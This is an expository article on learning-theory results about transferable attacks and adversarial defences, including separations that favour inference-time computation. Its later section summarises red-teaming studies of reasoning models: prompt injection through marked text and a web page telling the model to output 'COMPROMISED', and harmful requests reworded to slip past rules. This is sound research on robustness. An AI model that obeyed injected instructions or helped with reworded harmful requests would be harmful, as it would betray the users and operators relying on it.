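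Each of Bob's answers is wrong with probability ½. The chance that he gets at least 98% of the batch right is below 10^(−250), so his error almost certainly exceeds the 2ε required for the attack. It also almost certainly exceeds the 7ε in the definition of a defence. An attack excludes a defence when c + c′ − 1 − s′/2 > s. Here c′ is almost 1 and s′ is almost 0, so this reduces to c > s, which every defence must satisfy. Therefore no defence with up to 10^12 examples can withstand this Alice, although Bob has about seven million times as many examples as she does.

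Alice shouldn't send only positive inputs, because a Bob who always answers 1 would then make no errors. A transferable attack has to fool him too, even though he would be useless on natural inputs.

The attack becomes detectable somewhat before Bob has 2^100 examples. Once he has about 2^100/1,000, or 1.3 · 10^27, he can expect to find one of the batch inputs among his own examples. With ten times as many, he would know the labels of about ten batch inputs. He would rarely find a positive among them in a natural batch, but about half would be positive in Alice's batch.

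The example works only because the accuracy target allows some errors. Bob never learns which inputs are positive, so Alice asks questions that nobody with his data could answer. If the target allowed 0.1% error instead of 1%, no feasible learner could reach it and the general theorems wouldn't apply. Gluch and colleagues describe another transferable attack, built from public-key encryption, that doesn't have this limitation. In their task, every natural input displays its own label, so Bob can answer all natural inputs correctly. Alice's inputs display random labels instead, and encryption hides the correct ones.

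### Why this attack needs no cryptography

Głuch and colleagues proved that any transferable attack implies a cryptographic object called an EFID pair, provided the attacker is no larger than its opponents and is large enough to learn the task. An EFID pair consists of two distributions that small circuits can sample and that are statistically far apart, but that circuits of a given size can't distinguish. In ordinary cryptography, such pairs exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. The theorem seems to contradict the random-label example, which requires no cryptographic assumption.

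The two results are compatible because the circuits that sample the pair can draw labelled examples from the task. In the random-label task, these examples come from a table of 2^100 random labels, which no feasible circuit could store. The proof that the distributions are far apart also uses the ground truth to count errors. A pseudorandom generator has to work without such a table, and Głuch and colleagues point out that the usual construction of a generator from an EFID pair doesn't carry over automatically.

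We need cryptography to describe the table briefly. Suppose we replace the table with a secure pseudorandom function that has a 128-bit key, and label an input 1 if the function's output falls in the lowest 0.5% of its range. The class then has at most 2^128 functions, so its VC dimension is at most 128. Alice's attack still works against every efficient Bob, because otherwise he could tell the function from a random one. But a Bob with unlimited time could try all the keys and use the defence for bounded VC dimension. The attack here depends on Bob's limited computation, whereas with the full table it depends only on his limited data.

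### Is there a general test for attack or defence?

No known test determines whether an arbitrary learnable task has an attack or a defence. The general theorems don't provide one, because nobody can compute the value of their game for realistic circuit sizes. Researchers can decide only cases with special structure, such as uniform convergence, which allows a defence, or labels that Bob cannot infer, which allow an attack.

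For future work, Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and approximating the game with iterative algorithms, which improve strategies gradually using only part of the game at a time. Such an experiment could find a good attack or defence for a particular task, but it would test each one only against the opponents it had trained, not against every circuit within the size limit. Nobody has proved that either exists for a typical deep image classifier.

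## Do the results hold for generative tasks?

The two-way theorem fails for some generative tasks when the fixed party's circuit size is somewhat less than the square of its opponents'. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues built a task where every defence that publishes a model that needs little computation loses to some attacker, but no single attack fools every defender. Nobody knows whether the theorem holds for generative tasks when the gap is quadratic or larger.

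### Many valid answers

In a generative task, an input may have many valid answers. The ground truth becomes a function h(x, y), which is 0 if y is a valid answer to x and 1 if it isn't. Classification is the special case in which every x has exactly one valid y. The learner receives pairs (x, y) with a valid y, but these pairs don't show which other answers are also valid.

The classification proof does not work for generative tasks because two models can disagree on every input and both be right, as in the earlier task of naming a number greater than x.

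VC dimension doesn't carry over directly either, because its sample bounds assume that any function that disagrees with an example is wrong. If an example gives 7 as the answer to 5, an ERM would rule out the function x + 1, even though that function always gives a correct answer. One could instead count the patterns of right and wrong answers that a class of models produces, but Bob can't work out these patterns from examples alone.

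If Bob could check answers himself, every learnable task would have a simple defence against attackers of any size. He would publish f and flag x whenever f(x) is invalid. His flag rate on Alice's inputs would equal f's error on them, while his flag rate on natural inputs would be at most ε + δ. So if f erred on at least 10% of her inputs, for example, the two flag rates would differ by at least 0.10 − ε − δ. This defence would work for writing formal proofs, if that task is learnable, because checking a formal proof is fast. A counterexample to the two-way theorem therefore needs answers that Bob can't check.

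### Active adversarial defences

In an active adversarial defence, Bob may do more work after he has seen Alice's inputs.

1. In a training phase of size S_Train, Bob computes a model f and a flagging rule, publishes both, and keeps a private string.
2. Alice studies what he has published and sends a batch.
3. In an inference phase of size S_Inference, Bob computes his answers, possibly with the private string and fresh samples. He sets the flags with his published rule.

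The conditions are the same as for an ordinary defence in the 2026 paper, except that robustness applies to Bob's final answers instead of f's. The inference phase must also produce good answers on natural batches.

If Bob needs no training, his inference phase is a single defender who copes with every Alice, so no transferable attack works against defenders of that size. If the inference phase also needs no secrets or fresh samples and is small enough, he could publish it as his model, which would give him an ordinary defence. The size limit matters because the next theorem caps S_E, the number of gates needed to run the published model.

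### The separation in running time

For every size function S that is polynomial in n and large enough, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task with two properties.

- Bob has an active defence with training size S and inference size √S · poly(n), against attackers of size O(S).
- Bob has no ordinary defence of size O(S), even against attackers of size √S · S_E · poly(n).

This is the informal version of the paper's Theorem 7. The formal version has S^(1/(2η)) instead of √S, where η is a constant between ½ and 1 that comes from one of the assumptions. It also requires S_E to be smaller than S^(1 − 1/(2η)) by a factor polynomial in n. If we ignore polynomial factors and take η = 0.9 and S = 10^18, the inference phase has 10^10 gates and the published model may use at most 10^8 gates. If the model uses only 10^4 gates, attackers with 10^14 gates are large enough to defeat every ordinary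 defence.

The task is based on a long computation whose steps must run in order. Everyone knows its starting point. An input at level ℓ consists of the computation's state after ℓ steps, the number ℓ, and a short proof that the state is correct. Four properties of the task together produce the separation.

1. Every valid answer is itself an input at a higher level. The answer to an input at level ℓ must have level ℓ + √ℓ or more.
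2. Levels certify work. The whole computation takes τ = n · S^(1/η) steps, and a circuit needs more than about τ^η = n^η · S gates to have a real chance of producing a valid proof for its final state.
3. Encryption hides levels. Half of natural inputs are in the clear, and the other half are encrypted.
4. Alice can check answers. She can encrypt inputs in such a way that she is able to decrypt the model's answers, while Bob can't decrypt either.

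Natural inputs have level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so half of them are at level 1 and fewer than one in a million are above level 20. This makes the task easy to learn. Bob runs the computation well past level n and stores a state from there, which is a valid answer to almost every natural input.

The encryption is fully homomorphic, so Bob can compute an encrypted answer from an encrypted input without learning the input's level. It is also identity-based, meaning any string can serve as a public key. Each encrypted example includes the secret key for a random identity unrelated to the example's own encryption. Alice collects these keys from her samples and encrypts her test inputs under the matching identities.

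### How Alice finds an input the model fails on

Alice runs the published model on its own answers.

1. She takes a natural input in the clear.
2. She encrypts it under an identity whose key she has, runs f on it, decrypts the answer and checks the proof.
3. If the answer is valid, it becomes her next input and she returns to step 2. If it isn't, she tries again with a fresh encryption, up to log² n times.
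4. When all tries fail, she has found her input. With probability ½ she sends a fresh encryption of it, and otherwise she sends a natural input in the clear.

Each valid answer raises the level from ℓ to at least ℓ + √ℓ, which increases √ℓ by almost ½, so about 2,000 valid answers are enough to get from level 1 to level 1,000,000. If f kept giving valid answers, Alice would reach the final level τ after on the order of √τ rounds. But Bob's training and Alice's attack together have at most about 2S gates, too few to produce a proof for the final state. So f must give an invalid answer before Alice reaches τ.

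Half of Alice's inputs are in the clear and half are encrypted, as in natural data. Bob can't recognise the attack because encryption hides the unusually high level of the encrypted inputs, which he would notice if she sent the same inputs in the clear. She also has to test f on encrypted inputs, because Bob may have hidden a stronger model in the part of f that handles them.

The proof guarantees that f errs on at least half of the encrypted inputs Alice sends, and so on about a quarter of all her inputs. This rules out defences with an error bound below ¼, at all but finitely many input lengths. The same argument raises this threshold from ¼ to almost ½, because if f had any fixed chance of success on an input, however small, then for large n at least one of the log² n tries would almost certainly succeed.

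### How Bob answers it

In his active defence, Bob runs the computation during the training phase for as many steps as his budget allows. He publishes evenly spaced states from this run, and f outputs the lowest valid one.

In the inference phase, Bob takes the state in Alice's level-ℓ input, runs √ℓ more steps and extends the proof to cover them. For an input at level 1,000,000, that is 1,000 steps. If the input is encrypted, Bob does the same under encryption. An Alice of size O(S) can't reach level τ, so a circuit for √τ steps is always enough, and Bob doesn't have to flag any inputs.

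Bob needs little computation to do this because Alice's input already contains the result of the first ℓ steps. A published model too small to run √ℓ steps has to rely on states that Bob stored beforehand, and Alice can go beyond the last stored state.

However, this inference phase uses no secrets, no stored states and no fresh samples. If S_E were large enough, Bob could publish the inference phase as f and have an ordinary defence against the same attackers. Theorem 7 therefore separates models that need little compute to run from those that need more. It doesn't show that fixed models fail regardless of size.

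The task is also designed for one compute budget. A Bob with somewhat more than τ gates could finish the computation during training and publish its final state with a proof for level 4τ, which is a valid answer to every input. For η = 0.9 and S = 10^18, this would take about 10^20 gates, again ignoring polynomial factors. Since one answer, in plain or encrypted form, would then work for every input, the difficulty lies entirely in computing that answer and does not depend on how many functions Bob must choose between.

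### The assumptions

| Assumption | What it provides | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| Non-parallelizing languages | a long computation that circuits can't shorten much, even by working in parallel | running time |
| Incrementally verifiable computation | a short proof for every state, which anyone can extend by one step | running time |
| Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption | computing on encrypted data, with any string as a public key | running time and samples |
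| Strongly unforgeable signatures | signatures that nobody can make without the signing key | samples |
| Zero-knowledge SNARKs | a short proof that its maker knows many signatures, without revealing them | samples |

Some of these assumptions are stronger than their names suggest. Bob must be able to extend a proof that Alice made, which not every scheme for incrementally verifiable computation allows. The computation the encryption scheme needs per gate must also not grow with the depth of the circuit. Known methods achieve this only by also assuming circular security. Gluch and colleagues say they didn't try to minimise their assumptions.

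### Samples in place of computation

Theorem 8 gives a similar separation for samples. All parties now have polynomial size, and each party's budget is the number of samples it draws. There is a generative task for which the following holds for every polynomial K(n) ≥ n.

- Bob has an active defence that draws K samples in training and O(√K) at inference, against attackers with at most K/4 samples.
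- Bob has no ordinary defence with K samples, even against attackers with O(√K log² n) samples.

Signatures now replace computation steps. Each unencrypted example contains one signature, and the parties can get usable signatures only from these examples. An input at level ℓ contains a proof that its maker knows ℓ different signatures, and a valid answer must prove knowledge of at least ℓ + √ℓ different signatures.

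Suppose K is 1,000,000. Bob keeps 250,000 signatures from training and publishes a proof for every 500th level up to 250,000. Alice has at most 250,000 samples, so she can't produce an input above level 250,000. When her input arrives, Bob draws 4,000 more samples, takes 500 new signatures from them and proves that he knows 250,500. This answer is valid for every input she can make, because √250,000 = 500.

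Alice defeats an ordinary defence as before, by running f on its own answers until it fails. She needs the samples mainly for the identity keys they contain. The printed attack uses samples wastefully. For n = 256 and base-2 logarithms, it draws fewer than K samples only when K is above 26 million.

Bob doesn't need fresh samples in this construction. About 500,000 of his training examples are in the clear, and he publishes proofs based on only 250,000 of their signatures. He could keep 500 of the other signatures in his private string and use them at inference. He does need a proof that Alice hasn't seen, because she would turn any published proof into her next input. So this separation depends on keeping something secret until after the attack, whereas the separation in running time depends on how much computation it takes to run the model.

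### A task with neither an attack nor a defence

Corollary 9 follows from the separation in running time. For the same task, it states that there is

- no transferable attack of size O(S) against defenders of size √S · poly(n), and
- no adversarial defence of size O(S), even against attackers of size √S · S_E · poly(n).

Bob's inference phase alone rules out the attack. It needs no training, so it is a defender of size √S · poly(n). An Alice who attacks without seeing any model is equivalent to one who ignores f, so the inference phase answers her correctly. The second statement is the same as the one in Theorem 7.

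If the opponents have size S^(1/ρ), the corollary covers values of ρ up to some β below 2. With η = 0.9 and S = 10^18, β is about 1.3 for a published model of 10^4 gates and approaches 1.8 only for models so small that their size hardly matters.

The corollary shows that having a separate attack on each model doesn't always give one attack that transfers to all defenders. But this task does have a defence in the ordinary sense, since a single Bob of modest size answers every attacker of size O(S) correctly, whereas in the earlier example with 1,000 weak spots each Alice lost to a different Bob. He doesn't count as a defence formally only because the definition requires a published model that takes little compute to run.

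The task with signatures doesn't give a similar corollary. If Alice has ten times as many samples as Bob, she can make an input at a level far above the number of signatures he knows, encrypt it, and send it half the time. Bob can't prove a higher level, and her proof doesn't reveal the signatures he would need. Alice therefore has a transferable attack with only a constant-factor advantage in samples.

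### Experiments with reasoning models

Gluch and colleagues present Theorem 7 as formal evidence that more computation at inference can improve robustness, as experiments with reasoning models had already suggested. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used before answering. They didn't train the models against the attacks or describe the attacks to them.

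In one group of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic and other mathematical problems while ignoring any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything there except the closing marker, and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus 1, or the correct answer times 7. Some attacks used very long prompts, and others used a language model that had up to 25 attempts and could learn from earlier ones. In another test, the model looked up an answer on a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". The researchers also tested images altered to fool Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

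In many of these settings, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models used more computation. In some, it rose at first, possibly because a model needs a minimum amount of computation to follow the attacker's instructions. The success rate did not fall this way for some attacks that asked for help with harmful acts. The attacker often found a way to word the request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and human evaluators often disagreed about such cases.

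Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, used a simple method called budget forcing to control how long models reason. They found that longer reasoning can also make smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Phi-reasoning, more robust. But when the attacker had access to the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

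The benefit also seems to depend on training. McDonald and colleagues propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) that inference computation helps more when the components of the attacked data are closer to the training data. In their experiments, simple methods such as writing out intermediate steps greatly improved robustness if the model was already robust enough. More robust models consistently gained more robustness from computation, and differences in model size didn't explain this. They conclude that some training on attacked data makes later computation more effective.

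Results for older defences that compute on each input as it arrives were less encouraging. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and colleagues, who used attacks adapted to each defence. None of the defences they tested improved on a static one, and all increased the computation needed for inference.

### What the theorem implies for reasoning models

Theorem 7 shows that, for one artificial task, additional computation can help against every attacker up to a given size. No experiment with particular attacks could establish this. But the theorem doesn't predict whether a reasoning model gains robustness on an ordinary task, or how much.

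Once trained, a reasoning model is a fixed model, though it takes a lot of compute to run. So the theorem supports the claim that a model using more compute can be robust where every model using less fails. It doesn't imply that the model must stay unpublished, since Bob could publish his inference phase in that task without weakening it.

The tasks in the experiments also differ from the one in the theorem, which needs inputs with many valid answers. Zaremba and colleagues got their clearest gains on tasks with one correct answer or an unambiguous rule. The exceptions included requests where it was unclear which answers were acceptable. For tasks with a single correct answer, Bob can turn any active defence into an ordinary one by moving the extra computation into his flagging rule, as explained earlier. He still has to do that computation after the input arrives, so even an ordinary defence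 may need a lot of computation at inference.

Another difference is that Bob's inference phase in Theorem 7 ignores the model he trained, so the theorem can't explain why more robust training makes inference computation more useful, as *Get RICH or Die Scaling* reports. Gluch and colleagues describe their inference phase as a separate certified computation, unlike a model that reasons for longer. They leave open whether any task requires robust inference to reuse the trained model.

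The theorem also doesn't cover the reversal that Wu and colleagues found. The definition of an active defence counts only errors in Bob's final answers, and Alice chooses her batch before he computes them, so it excludes harm from the intermediate steps and an attacker who can change her input after reading those steps.

### The open question at a quadratic gap

Gluch and colleagues ask whether every learnable generative task admits a transferable attack or an adversarial defence when the fixed party has a quadratic advantage, or at least some polynomial one. Corollary 9 applies only below a quadratic gap, and the classification proof works only when answers are unique, so neither settles the question.

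Much of that proof still works. Bob's payoff can count any valid answer as correct. If the value of the game is below 1, Alice's short list of circuits is a transferable attack, just as in classification. Otherwise, Bob has a circuit B* of size O(S) that does well against every small Alice. He can publish an ordinary learned model f and use B* to answer after Alice's input arrives. This gives him an active defence, although its error on natural inputs may be around 10% with the constants from the classification corollary. So at a quadratic gap, a learnable generative task has at least a transferable attack or an active defence of this weaker kind. Whether Bob can always replace the active defence with a published model remains open.

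The task from Theorem 7 probably won't provide a counterexample at a larger gap. Alice could run the computation for about S steps, encrypt the state she has reached and send it half of the time. Bob would have to run about √S further steps to answer, which he couldn't do with far fewer than √S gates. This would be a transferable attack if the computation has no shortcuts between its intermediate states, but the proof of Theorem 7 assumes only that there is no fast way to reach the final state.
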